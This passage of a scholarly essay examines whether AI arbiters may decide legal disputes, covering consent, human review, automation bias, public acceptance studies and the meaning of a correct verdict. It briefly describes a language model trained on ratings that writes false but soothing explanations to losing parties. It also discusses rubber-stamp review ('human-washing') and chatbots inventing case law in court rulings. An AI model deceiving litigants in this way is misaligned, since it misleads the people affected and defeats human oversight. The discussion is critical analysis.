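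Democratic approval could supply that part if citizens know what they are approving and, as Lazar stresses, can later withdraw their approval. A parliament can always repeal the law that set up an AI arbiter, but after twenty years the country might have few experienced judges left to take over. Tasioulas warns of this loss of skill, since people learn to judge by deciding real cases. Voters would then be like the workers in Danaher's warehouse, who could switch off the software at any time but wouldn't be able to find anything without it.

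## The view that AI may decide with consent and human review

Estlund's surgeon is allowed to operate mainly because her patient agreed, and an AI arbiter could perhaps gain the right to decide a case in the same way. Sir Geoffrey Vos defended a version of this view during his last two years as Master of the Rolls. He would let machines decide small, routine disputes if Parliament first changed the law, both sides gave informed consent, and a human court remained available as a last resort.

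Other judges and institutions rely more on human review. Consent is supposed to give the machine a right to decide, while review is supposed to catch its mistakes and leave a person responsible for the ruling. Either safeguard can be formally in place but have very little effect.

### How Vos changed his mind

Vos started from a more protective position. In a 2024 Oxford lecture, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, he proposed a fundamental right to human oversight of "decisions requiring empathy or emotional intelligence", the Law Gazette reported, though he conceded that these would be hard to define. He also claimed that people would never accept machines making such decisions about their lives.

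Six months later, in his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) at Durham, he called that claim "perhaps too unequivocal". He remembered a school debate about speed cameras, which most people at the time thought the public would never put up with. Critics had also persuaded him that some parents might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a custody decision. He still doubted that people would readily accept this.

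Speed cameras are a limited precedent. A camera measures only a car's speed, and a driver who disputes the reading can go before a human magistrate. In a custody case, the parents' consent does not cover the child, who has the most at stake.

Vos became much more confident about routine cases. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), he said nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess personal injury damages in a couple of minutes, when a claimant might wait two years for a judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (April 2026), he predicted that machines would at first decide such cases only by agreement, but that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic". He based this mostly on the low cost of machine decisions and younger people's impatience with legal formality, and cited no survey. He also warned of high levels of dissatisfaction if courts introduced the machines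 without care and consent.

If agreement becomes automatic, it may also stop being informed. People click through terms of service automatically, and few could say what they agreed to.

Throughout these speeches, Vos treated court decisions as different from other official decisions because they are final. A pensioner can ask a court to correct a machine's miscalculation of her pension, but if a machine also replaces the court, she cannot appeal any further. In April he thought human judges would surely still be needed for final appeals, but by August he was asking whether every case should keep a human judge.

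### What Parliament would have to allow

Vos would begin with injury damages and the valuation of shares in company disputes. Injury damages suit a machine because English judges already work from published ranges for each type of injury, compare earlier awards, and add losses such as wages. A report by the French lawyers' group Le Club des Juristes, which Vos cited, also recommended considering algorithms for this work. But judges often have to decide first whether a claimant's back hurts as much as he says, which they can't determine from a table of awards.

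In a lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Vos argued that only legislation could take away the right to a human decision in the courts. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law", and he thinks an AI can probably never be one. At Durham he had argued that training dictates a machine's answers, so it can imitate independence without having it. He admitted that upbringing shapes human judges too, and gave more weight to the fact that a machine can't feel mercy or sympathy.

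The point about sympathy doesn't obviously support his conclusion, since sympathy for one side can make a judge less impartial. The power to retrain the model supports it better, since a human judge would not be independent if a minister could change her rulings.

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, sees more room for AI decisions in existing law. In a speech reported by Legal Futures (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*), he described two routes. People can already waive article 6 rights if they do so voluntarily and with proper information, so parties could agree to let AI decide a class of disputes. Alternatively, AI could make the first decision in fields such as planning and welfare, and a human court could review it. He also mentioned low-value civil disputes as a possible area for experiments, but said that serious criminal cases were "plainly a very different matter".

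The review route does not require consent, so it depends entirely on what the human court may reconsider. In Bryan v United Kingdom (1995), a man challenged a planning inspector who was not fully independent because a minister could remove the inspector from the case. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because the inspector had followed a fair, court-like procedure in a specialist field and the High Court could correct his legal errors.

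Tsfayo v United Kingdom (2006) reached the opposite result. A woman had claimed housing benefit late, and a review board disbelieved her explanation. The board included councillors from the authority that would have to pay. The High Court could not hear her evidence again, so its review was not enough. Many welfare disputes also depend on whether the claimant is believed. If an AI rejected a claimant's account, a human court would probably have to hear the claimant's evidence itself, which would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

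### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association already sells something close to this middle position. Arbitration is private judging by agreement, and courts will usually enforce the result. Since late 2025 the association and its international arm, together known as the AAA-ICDR, have offered an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone. It handles claims up to a fixed value, which Vos, after looking into it, could only say was either $25,000 or $50,000. Brodies' *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), an article by a Scottish law firm, sets out the procedure:

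1. The party bringing the dispute files a brief overview of the issues, and the other side files a brief response within 10 business days.
2. Each side sends in its full case, with its documents and legal authorities.
3. The program picks out the main issues and summarises each side's position.
4. The two sides check the summaries of their own submissions and point out any mistakes.
5. The program drafts a decision.
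6. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, corrects it if necessary and issues the final decision.

The association says it trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by human arbitrators. This should help the system write awards like those of the association's arbitrators, reflecting any habits they share, such as trusting builders' invoices too readily.

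Letting the parties check the summaries is the best feature of the design. In the earlier example of a builder whose opponent had approved extra work by email, the builder would see that the summary of his case left out the email and could say so before the program drafted anything. Few human judges give litigants this chance. But if the program mentions the email and then gives it too little weight, the builder can't correct that in the summary and has to rely on the human arbitrator.

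The association promises faster and cheaper awards, but this is a forecast by the organisation selling the service. An independent test would have to compare similar disputes with and without the program. Vos said in August 2026 that it remained to be seen how popular such schemes would be. He saw no reason in principle why competent businesses should not agree to one, but warned that a losing party might ask a court to refuse enforcement on public policy grounds.

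The obvious place to copy the scheme in Britain is construction adjudication, a fast procedure whose result binds the parties until a court or arbitrator finally decides the dispute. Brodies notes that the government's default rules for adjudication, and one widely used family of building contracts, require the adjudicator to be a natural person. Both could allow an AI-written draft if a human adjudicator really made the decision.

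### Agreeing to a machine in the small print

Two construction firms with lawyers can probably protect their own interests, but most people encounter arbitration in the small print of a phone contract or credit card agreement. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T after it charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. Their contract required individual arbitration, which hardly anyone would pursue over such a small sum. In 2011 the US Supreme Court enforced that requirement, which stopped them from joining other customers in a class action.

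The Concepcions had signed a contract with an arbitration clause, but customers rarely understand such clauses. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that, among surveyed credit card holders whose contracts contained one, fewer than 7% realised that they could not sue in court. If American companies could add an AI arbiter to the same clause, millions of people would have legally consented to it without thinking about it.

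English law is stricter. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. A company therefore couldn't send a customer's small claim to an AI arbitrator unless the customer agreed after the dispute arose, even though Vos and Sales think small claims are the most suitable for AI.

Under European human rights law, whether consent is free also depends on what happens to someone who refuses. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration in order to compete, and arbitrators upheld her two-year ban for doping. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that she had not accepted freely, because refusing would have meant giving up earning a living from her sport. The arbitration therefore had to meet the standards of article 6, which it had breached by refusing her a public hearing. By the same reasoning,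 a tenant who can't rent anywhere without accepting an AI arbiter hasn't waived her right to a judge.

Consent must also be informed. Vos conceded that in most countries nobody has yet built the dedicated models that courts would need, or tested them for reliability and bias. Until somebody does, a litigant can't learn how often the machine makes mistakes, or whether it makes more of them about people like her.

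### A machine today or a judge in two years

Vos's comparison between a few minutes and two years also raises the question of whether the choice is free. Suppose a roofer can't work after a fall. A judge would award him £30,000 in two years' time, and an AI arbiter that tends to be less generous would award him £24,000 today. He chooses the AI arbiter because he has rent to pay next month.

Courts wouldn't ordinarily treat this pressure as a reason to undo his choice. Injured people often accept low settlements because they can't wait, and those settlements bind them. But with a settlement, the roofer knows exactly what he will get before he gives up his claim. When he agrees to an AI arbiter, he accepts whatever it decides, which might be nothing. Parliament could let him see the award first and give him a month to ask for a judge instead. The award would then be closer to an expert's suggestion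 than to a judgment, and much easier to justify.

The state has also created the wait. When a government underfunds its courts, the queue for a judge grows and the machine becomes more attractive, though nobody is forced to use it. One test is whether people would still choose the machine if a judge could hear them within, say, three months. If most would, their consent is good evidence that they want it. If not, they mainly want to escape the queue, which the government could shorten by hiring judges.

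The pressure to consent is greatest on a defendant held in prison before trial. If a jury can't hear his case for a year and a machine could hear it tomorrow, an innocent man might choose the machine just for a chance to go home. Vos has asked whether offenders should be able to choose a machine to sentence them, but left the question open. If they could, they would presumably choose whichever was more lenient.

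Both sides have to agree to use the program, and the roofer's opponent is an insurer with thousands of closed cases. If the insurer has access to the program, it can run those cases through it and might find that awards are low for broken wrists and high for brain injuries. It would then agree to use the program only for wrists. The roofer has one case and doesn't know how the program treats wrists. A court could reduce the insurer's advantage by publishing the program's results on old cases by type of injury.

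Before a dispute, both sides may be willing to accept an AI arbiter, but ordinary people don't think about what they are signing. Once a dispute has started, people pay attention, but somebody who owes money gains from two years' delay and so has good reason to refuse. A strictly voluntary scheme may therefore take few cases from the courts. Governments that want to shorten the queue will be tempted to make AI arbitration the default, with a fee or a longer wait for anyone who opts out.

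### What reviewers miss

Human review is supposed to protect people even when their consent is weak. At Durham, Vos doubted that human review would last. He said that checking a machine's advice in every case would be slow and expensive, and might become impossible as machines improve.

Sales warned that automation bias becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more reliable, and that the human reviewer can gradually turn into a rubber stamp, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *AI искове, AI съдия*.

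An experiment on doctors shows how strong the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
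|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got most of the scans wrong. Judges might be better at resisting wrong suggestions, because they usually have more time than radiologists and can hear from lawyers on both sides. Even so, the study is a reason not to let junior staff do the checking.

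Judges do not follow every algorithm's advice, however. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), analysed an experiment covering about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to demand cash bail saw a risk score and recommendation in a random selection of the cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of his decisions. Unlike the bail algorithm in the New York simulation, they would also have done worse than the judge if they had replaced him.

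Evidence that judges can ignore a score is only mildly reassuring about AI-written drafts. The Wisconsin judge received a score but still had to reason through the case himself, whereas someone reviewing an AI-written judgment starts from a finished argument. Dame Victoria Sharp was concerned about this kind of influence when she said, according to The Justice Gap, that an independent judge needs freedom from "hidden dependencies that shape the answer before the judge has fully reasoned".

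Whether rubber-stamping matters depends partly on what review is for. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and alert reviewers catch 80 of the mistakes, leaving 20. A better program gets only 20 of the same 1,000 wrong, but its reviewers have grown careless and catch only 4, leaving 16. Litigants as a group are slightly better off with the second program, even with careless reviewers. Anyone who cares only about the quality of decisions could accept this and might even dismiss the reviewers. But a prisoner who wants a person to take responsibility for his sentence no longer gets that from the review.

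### Judges who signed invented cases

Some judges have already issued rulings without checking them properly. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including quotations that no court had written. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley made public that October, both confirmed that AI was involved. An intern had used ChatGPT on Neals's opinion, and a law clerk had used Perplexity, a similar tool, on Wingate's order. Both judges said their staff had filed the documents before the usual checks were complete. The courts had a system of human review, but people skipped it under ordinary work pressure.

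India has had similar cases. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice, described a trial court in Andhra Pradesh that relied on four nonexistent Supreme Court judgments, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*. He said the Supreme Court held that such a decision was misconduct and not merely an error, which gives judges a personal reason to check their citations. American judges have less to fear from litigants, who generally can't sue them for damages, even over a ruling as bad as Judge Stump's.

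Chandrachud also described a tribunal that cited real judgments but attributed invented passages to them. He reckoned a reader can expose a non-existent case in 30 seconds, but an invented paragraph in a real judgment will survive every casual check. A reviewer with five minutes will therefore tend to catch crude mistakes and miss plausible ones. Mistakes in judging a witness are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has no source to look up.

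He wants courts to record each use of AI and give litigants a way to challenge its errors. In the Oristano case, such a record might have shown whether the judge decided before he asked the chatbot for reasons. The losing company could then have argued about what happened instead of about one stray line.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

Even a conscientious reviewer needs to know how to judge a case. Sales pointed out that young lawyers learn by reading fifty cases, writing a note and having someone more experienced criticise it, and that AI is taking over this work. Like Tasioulas, he expects judges to lose their skills too if they stop doing the work. According to Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), he thought a wrong answer was a smaller long-term danger than the risk that people "gradually lose the ability to know"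 when an answer is wrong.

His remedy is to train some lawyers and judges without AI, and to invest heavily in a smaller group of experts who can supervise it. The training makes sense, and the radiologists' results support it, since the most experienced of them were best at resisting wrong suggestions. But each expert in a smaller group would have to check more rulings, and Vos's example of a judge with 1,000 machine-made decisions shows the danger of that. The experts would need a limit on how many rulings they may sign in a day.

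Who buys the tools will affect whether such a limit lasts. In a lecture covered by Rozenberg in *Intelligence v Independence*, Sharp warned that if courts choose and evaluate AI mainly for efficiency, managerial aims may come before the judges' constitutional role. A manager who measures success by cases closed per week will see careful reviewers as the main source of delay.

Courts could measure how well human review works. Airport security software sometimes inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether the screeners notice. A court could similarly mix 100 deliberately wrong drafts with 5,000 real ones, and withdraw the planted ones before any became a ruling. If judges caught only 60, the court would know that they were missing about 40% of mistakes of that kind.

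A court could also have judges decide one case in twenty without seeing the program's draft, then compare their decisions with the drafts. Out of 10,000 cases, judges would decide 500 this way, which at three hours each would take 1,500 hours, compared with 30,000 for deciding every case by hand. The judges would also stay in practice. When a judge and the program disagreed, either could be wrong, but the court would know which files to read again.

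## Whether people accept decisions made by AI

Courts depend on most losing defendants paying without a visit from a bailiff. If fewer of them paid when an AI arbiter made the ruling, enforcement would use up some of the time and money the arbiter was meant to save. Vos and others who favour machine decisions expect people to accept them once they prove reliable, while critics expect that people won't accept them however reliable the machine is. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that a language model's consistency helps with technical tasks but puts people off when a case calls for a value judgement. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* draws on the psychology of fair procedure to argue that AI judging can make trials seem less fair.

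General opinion polls can't settle whether people accept decisions made by AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use computed risk scores for people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. But respondents were judging the practice in the abstract, and the software only advised. The survey didn't measure how people react to a ruling against them after they have had their say.

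### Fair treatment and obedience

Most research on this starts from the work of the American psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), his team asked 1,575 people in Chicago how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had a right to be obeyed reported breaking the law less, whether or not they expected to be caught. That belief depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities had treated them fairly, and much less on whether they got the result they wanted.

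People tend to call a procedure fair if they can state their side and the decision-maker gives reasons. They value having a say partly because it might change the result, but also as a sign of respect. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. They still rated the procedure fairer than students who couldn't comment at all did. A machine can let a litigant influence the result, but it is less obvious that talking to one makes her feel respected.

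Tyler's finding has limits even for human courts. He relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and law-abiding people may already think better of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) and concluded that it had not shown that fair treatment causes people to obey. The research also dealt almost entirely with human officials, so researchers still had to test whether the same things matter when a machine decides.

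### A gap of about half a point

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test in two experiments on American adults, chosen to match the national population in age, sex, race and politics. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of three stories about a man called John Smith, and the decision went against him in all three. In the first, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudged lens. In the second, he was denied bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he was sentenced to the maximum of 15 years for manslaughter after he robbed a bank and frightened a teller, who died of a heart attack.

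The researchers also randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or impossible to follow. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants.

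| Version of the story | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refund refused (2020) | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail refused (2020) | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Maximum sentence (2020) | 4.97 | 4.42 |
| Bail refused without a hearing (2021) | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Bail refused after a hearing (2021) | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Bail refused, reasoning impossible to follow (2021) | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Bail refused, reasoning easy to follow (2021) | 4.94 | 4.32 |

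On average, people rated the algorithm lower than the human, by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. Chen and colleagues call this difference the human-AI fairness gap. The gap was somewhat larger for the prison sentence than for the refund, but that could easily be chance, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that people mind machines much more when the stakes are high. The type of case mattered more than who decided it. People thought an algorithm that gave John 15 years was fairer than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund, perhaps because they distrust arbitration that a shop requires in its terms of sale.

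In the second experiment, a hearing raised the average rating by 0.29 and reasoning that people could follow raised it by 0.30. Together these are about as large as the gap, and an algorithm with both scored about the same as a human with neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that a court could offset the gap by giving litigants a better procedure before a machine than they now get from a judge. This could work for a small claim that a judge would otherwise decide on paper in ten minutes.

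But a human judge who gave John a hearing still scored well above an algorithm that did the same. The gap was slightly wider with a hearing than without one, though again this could be chance. So a hearing makes up for the algorithm's disadvantage only if human courts stay too busy to offer hearings too. The experiment may also understate the value of a hearing, because about a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had one.

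The other advantage in the story was that the decision-maker worked through a flowchart, and anyone could trace how much each factor mattered and what would have happened if it had been different. The designers of a simple risk score can promise this, but nobody can yet promise it for a language model. A language model could give John a fluent explanation, but the experiment didn't test whether people would value that as much.

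### Why people marked the algorithm down

To explain the gap, Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether he would feel he had been able to make his case. They then estimated how much of the gap in the bail experiment each belief accounted for:

- accuracy, 29.3%
- thoroughness, 27.3%
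- understanding John's perspective, 12.0%
- a chance to make his case, 2.0%

These figures favour Vos's view. Evidence that a machine does the job well should change people's minds if they mainly doubt its ability, but not if they mainly want a fellow human to understand them.

However, the researchers had told participants that both the algorithm and the human judge could predict John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy". Participants still trusted the algorithm less, so a court shouldn't expect people to believe its AI arbiter is reliable just because it says so. A long public record might persuade them, but the experiment couldn't show whether it would.

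The percentages are also less certain than they look. The researchers varied who decided the case, but not how accurate participants thought the human or robot judge was, so they had to assume that nothing else explained the link between this belief and the fairness rating. Participants also rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, so someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge could have given it a low fairness score and then a low accuracy score to match. A better test would tell some participants that the robot makes half as many mistakes as the human judge and others that it makes twice as many, then compare their fairness ratings.

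Both experiments took place before ChatGPT appeared, and the story described a program that used "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques". People who now talk to a chatbot every day may picture something different. They may trust such a program more, or they may trust it less because they have seen chatbots make things up.

### What people think when AI only helps

People accept AI much more readily when a human judge still decides. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports a survey of 2,246 people in Kenya, where courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases. The sample matched the country's population in age, sex and region. Participants read about four people who had broken the letter of a rule without defeating its purpose. In one story, Martin rides his motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although the law bans such taxis from malls to protect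 shoppers from injury. The court then rules for or against him, guided by research from either a legal researcher or "a special computer program".

On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the legitimacy of the court's decision at 3.51 on average when a person had done the research and 3.49 when a program had. The survey used the word "legitimate", but it measured acceptance. People gave higher ratings when the court followed the purpose of the rule (3.59) than when it followed the wording (3.40), so careless reading alone is unlikely to explain why they rated the two kinds of researcher alike.

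The result is good evidence that Kenyans don't mind judges using software for research. It is weak evidence about AI arbiters, because the court made every decision. Some participants may also have taken "a special computer program" to mean something like a search engine, which would worry them less than a program that recommends who should win.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in the United States in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The fairness gap disappeared when a human considered an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the human hardly checked the recommendation. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an online experiment, but its sample of 264 people may have been too small to detect a modest difference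 between the human judge and the hybrid.

Human review closed the gap completely for white and conservative participants, but only partly for black liberals. Perhaps people who already distrust judges are less reassured by a judge's review. This would fit another American study, by Kim and Peng (2024), which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises. Most participants in that study preferred human judges, but members of ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the ethnic majority did.

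### Reasons, including empty ones

In a German study, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested whether better reasons could make up for the lack of a human decision-maker. They showed 4,250 people three official letters, each refusing a request. An Afghan asylum seeker wanted to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a nearby bilingual nursery place, and a graduate wanted to study for a master's degree in psychology. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

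Some of the letters gave no reason for the decision. Others said only that it followed "the applicable regulations", or listed the general criteria. The most specific letters also applied the criteria to the mother's case, saying either that the nurseries she had chosen were full or that she might have got a place if she had also considered nurseries further away.

When no reason was given, people rated the automated decision more than half a point lower than the official's on a 7-point scale. A specific reason raised the rating of the official's decision by about 0.8 and the automated one by about 1.2, which cut the gap to roughly 0.2. For the asylum seeker and the student, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. So in these cases, people rated an automated decision that came with a specific reason about as highly as an official's decision that came with one. The hearing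 in the American bail story didn't bring the ratings this close.

The experiment used official letters rather than trials, and the researchers wrote the reasons, so participants never saw what a real system would produce. But a language model could easily write a personal explanation for everyone it refuses, which a busy official often can't do. If the finding also applies to courts, it suggests that people would accept AI arbiters built on language models more readily than the older algorithms most people have been asked about.

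It also suggests that acceptance is rather easy to get. The sentence about applicable regulations raised the rating of human decisions by about 0.4 and of automated ones by about 0.3, even though it contained no new information, since officials must always follow the regulations.

### Onlookers, winners and losers

In all the studies so far, participants judged what happened to somebody else. The studies are therefore a good guide to how the public might react to news about AI courts, but not to how a litigant would feel. Winners rarely complain about the procedure, so a court should mostly want to know how losers would feel.

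*For me or against me?* describes six experiments with 2,794 participants. The participants included business students in Asia and working adults from the United States and elsewhere, according to the researchers' summary, HKUST's *Bad News Seems Fairer When It Comes From AI* (2026). Each participant imagined a workplace dispute, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, with a bonus or promotion at stake. In the scenario, either a manager or an AI system then ruled for or against them.

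People who won thought the decision was fair whoever made it. But people who lost thought the decision was fairer when it came from AI, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found among onlookers. The losers saw the AI as unemotional, so they had less reason to suspect it of a grudge. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers reminded them that AI can be biased.

Earlier research on consumers found a slightly different pattern. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of people whose applications a company had accepted or rejected. Accepted applicants were less pleased when an algorithm had chosen them than when a person had, because it is easier to take credit for impressing a person. The difference was smaller among rejected applicants. In three experiments with American participants, Miazek and Bocian (2025) found that people's tendency to see decisions in their own favour as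 fair was weaker when AI made the decision.

None of these studies shows that losing litigants would prefer an AI arbiter. An employee has good reasons to wonder whether her manager likes her colleague better, since they all work together. A litigant has usually never met the judge, and a judge who knows one of the parties must step aside. So the AI's apparent lack of emotion is a bigger advantage over a manager than over a judge. A tenant might react like the employee if he believes that the local judge always sides with landlords, or like the onlookers if he trusts the court.

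The losers in these experiments also lost nothing, because their bonus was imaginary. Someone who has just lost £8,000 will probably look much harder for faults in how the case was decided, and the use of an AI arbiter is an obvious thing to point to.

### What people in real disputes do

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows litigants after an AI arbiter has ruled against them. The nearest evidence comes from online shopping. Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute system, reported in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012) that buyers who had taken a dispute through the system went on to use the site more, even if they lost, unless the dispute had lasted more than six weeks.

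This evidence is better than a questionnaire in one respect, because the buyers were spending their own money. It also suggests that a quick loss annoys people less than a slow one, which supports Vos's view that litigants will value speed. But Rule's employer had an interest in the result, buyers were not randomly assigned to the system, and many disputes ended in a settlement rather than a ruling. A buyer may also return to eBay for its low prices even if she thinks the decision was unfair.

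Online courts could provide better data, but so far humans decide their cases. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, for example, handles small claims online and regularly surveys its users, but its human members write the decisions. Its surveys show how people feel about taking a case to court through a website, and dislike of that process may account for some of the dislike that researchers attribute to AI.

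### Acceptance that people would withdraw if they knew more

Even if losing litigants did accept an AI arbiter's decisions, they might be mistaken to do so. In the human review experiments, participants were as satisfied with a reviewer who barely looked at the recommendation as with one who studied it. A government could therefore win public confidence by hiring a few people to sign thousands of drafts a day. Chen and colleagues call this "human-washing", by analogy with companies that advertise minor environmental measures to distract from serious pollution.

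The 2022 article by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warned that an unscrupulous designer could offer long hearings that never affect the result and soothing explanations that aren't true. With a language model, this deception could happen without anyone intending it, because training on human ratings may teach the model to write to the losing side in a way that leaves people satisfied. If it refuses a tenant's claim because she phrased it clumsily, then writes her a kind letter that bases the refusal on the lease, she may well think she got a fair hearing.

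People can also be wrong to reject a decision. If an AI arbiter made half as many mistakes as the judges it replaced, tenants who refused to use it out of distrust would wrongly lose their homes more often. So a fairness rating, whether high or low, isn't strong evidence of a system's quality.

Researchers could test whether acceptance is well founded by telling losing litigants how often the arbiter errs, how long the reviewer spent on their case, and whether different arguments would have changed the result, then asking again whether they accept the decision. If most still do, their acceptance deserves much more weight. The drop in the HKUST experiments after a reminder about bias suggests that some people would stop accepting the decision.

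It would also help to compare people who rightly lost with people who wrongly lost. Suppose 1,000 tenants lose, 100 of them by mistake, and 10% of each group appeals. The tenants apparently can't tell a bad ruling from a good one, so the fact that 900 didn't appeal is almost no evidence that the court was accurate. If 60% of the wronged tenants appeal and only 10% of the others do, not appealing is much better evidence that a ruling was right, and the appeals will find most of the mistakes.

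### A trial that follows the losing side

Only a field trial with real money at stake could show whether losing litigants accept AI decisions. A court could begin with money claims of up to, say, £2,000, and invite both sides to take part. If both agreed, it would randomly assign their case to a human judge, an AI arbiter, or a judge who reviews an AI draft. Every loser would keep the right to a fresh hearing before a human. Without random assignment, people who already like technology would choose the AI arbiter and then report that they were happy with it.

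The main measure should be whether the losing side pays without the court enforcing the ruling. Researchers would also record who appeals, and interview the losers soon after the ruling and again a year later. The interviewers should be human and independent of the court. As the 2022 article notes, earlier experiments found that people rate a computer more favorably when the same computer asks for the rating, so an AI arbiter that ended each case with its own satisfaction survey would get inflated ratings.

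The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 70% of losing defendants pay voluntarily after a judge's ruling, and the court wants to know whether an AI arbiter reduces that to 65%. Researchers would need about 1,370 losing defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If defendants lose 70% of cases, that means roughly 2,000 cases per group, or 6,000 across three groups, which is not a lot for a national small claims court.

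Defendants might comply with AI rulings more often only because the rulings come sooner. A defendant who gets a ruling the next day may still have the money to pay, whereas a year later he may be bankrupt. To control for this, the court could hold back half of the AI rulings until a judge would have decided. A long deliberate delay is hard to defend, but a few weeks might be acceptable if the court could also speed up the judges in the experiment. Experienced judges would then decide a random sample of all the cases again, without seeing the original rulings, to find out whether the losers had accepted wrong rulings.

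A court system can run an experiment of this kind. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) describes one in which researchers gave judges an AI assistant. Judges trained on it logged in 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had taken only a generic course. The experiment examined whether judges would accept AI, and a similar one could examine whether the people they rule against would accept it.

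Some litigants will refuse to take part, and their refusals are evidence of how far people accept AI decisions. If nine in ten defendants insist on a judge, acceptance is far from becoming automatic, even if the tenth is content. If most agree, and the losers pay as readily as they would after a human ruling, Vos's prediction will have good support for small debts. Courts would still know little about how people accept a machine's decision on custody or prison, because they could hardly assign those cases by lot to find out.

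## How to tell whether a verdict is correct

If experienced judges decide a sample of cases again, they will expose an AI arbiter's mistakes only when they are right themselves, and courts seldom find out whether they are. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but after most trials nobody ever obtains the ground truth, an independently known right answer to check the verdict against.

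### What "correct" can mean

A court can be wrong about what happened or what the law says. Suppose a landlord claims that a tenant never paid her March rent. A bank statement may settle the factual question of whether the tenant paid. But if she paid on 3 March and the bank was shut on the 1st, the court may also have to decide whether the payment counts as late, which is a question of law. Two careful judges might answer it differently even if they agree on every date.

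In criminal trials, the right verdict may also differ from what really happened. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) distinguishes a procedural sense of "correct" from an omniscient one. If a thief goes free because the only witness saw him in the dark, the acquittal is procedurally correct, although an all-knowing observer would call him guilty. If developers score an AI arbiter on what really happened and count every mistake equally, it will do best by convicting whenever guilt is more likely than not, which is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

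Some legal questions may have no right answer. In Riggs v Palmer (1889), New York's highest court had to decide whether a man who had poisoned his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills didn't mention murderers. The court refused him the estate on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, but two judges dissented. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the case to argue that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. His main opponent, H. L. A. Hart, thought that legal rules eventually run out, and that a judge must then choose and so make new law. Other critics doubted that anyone can weigh fit against justification precisely enough to rule out a tie.

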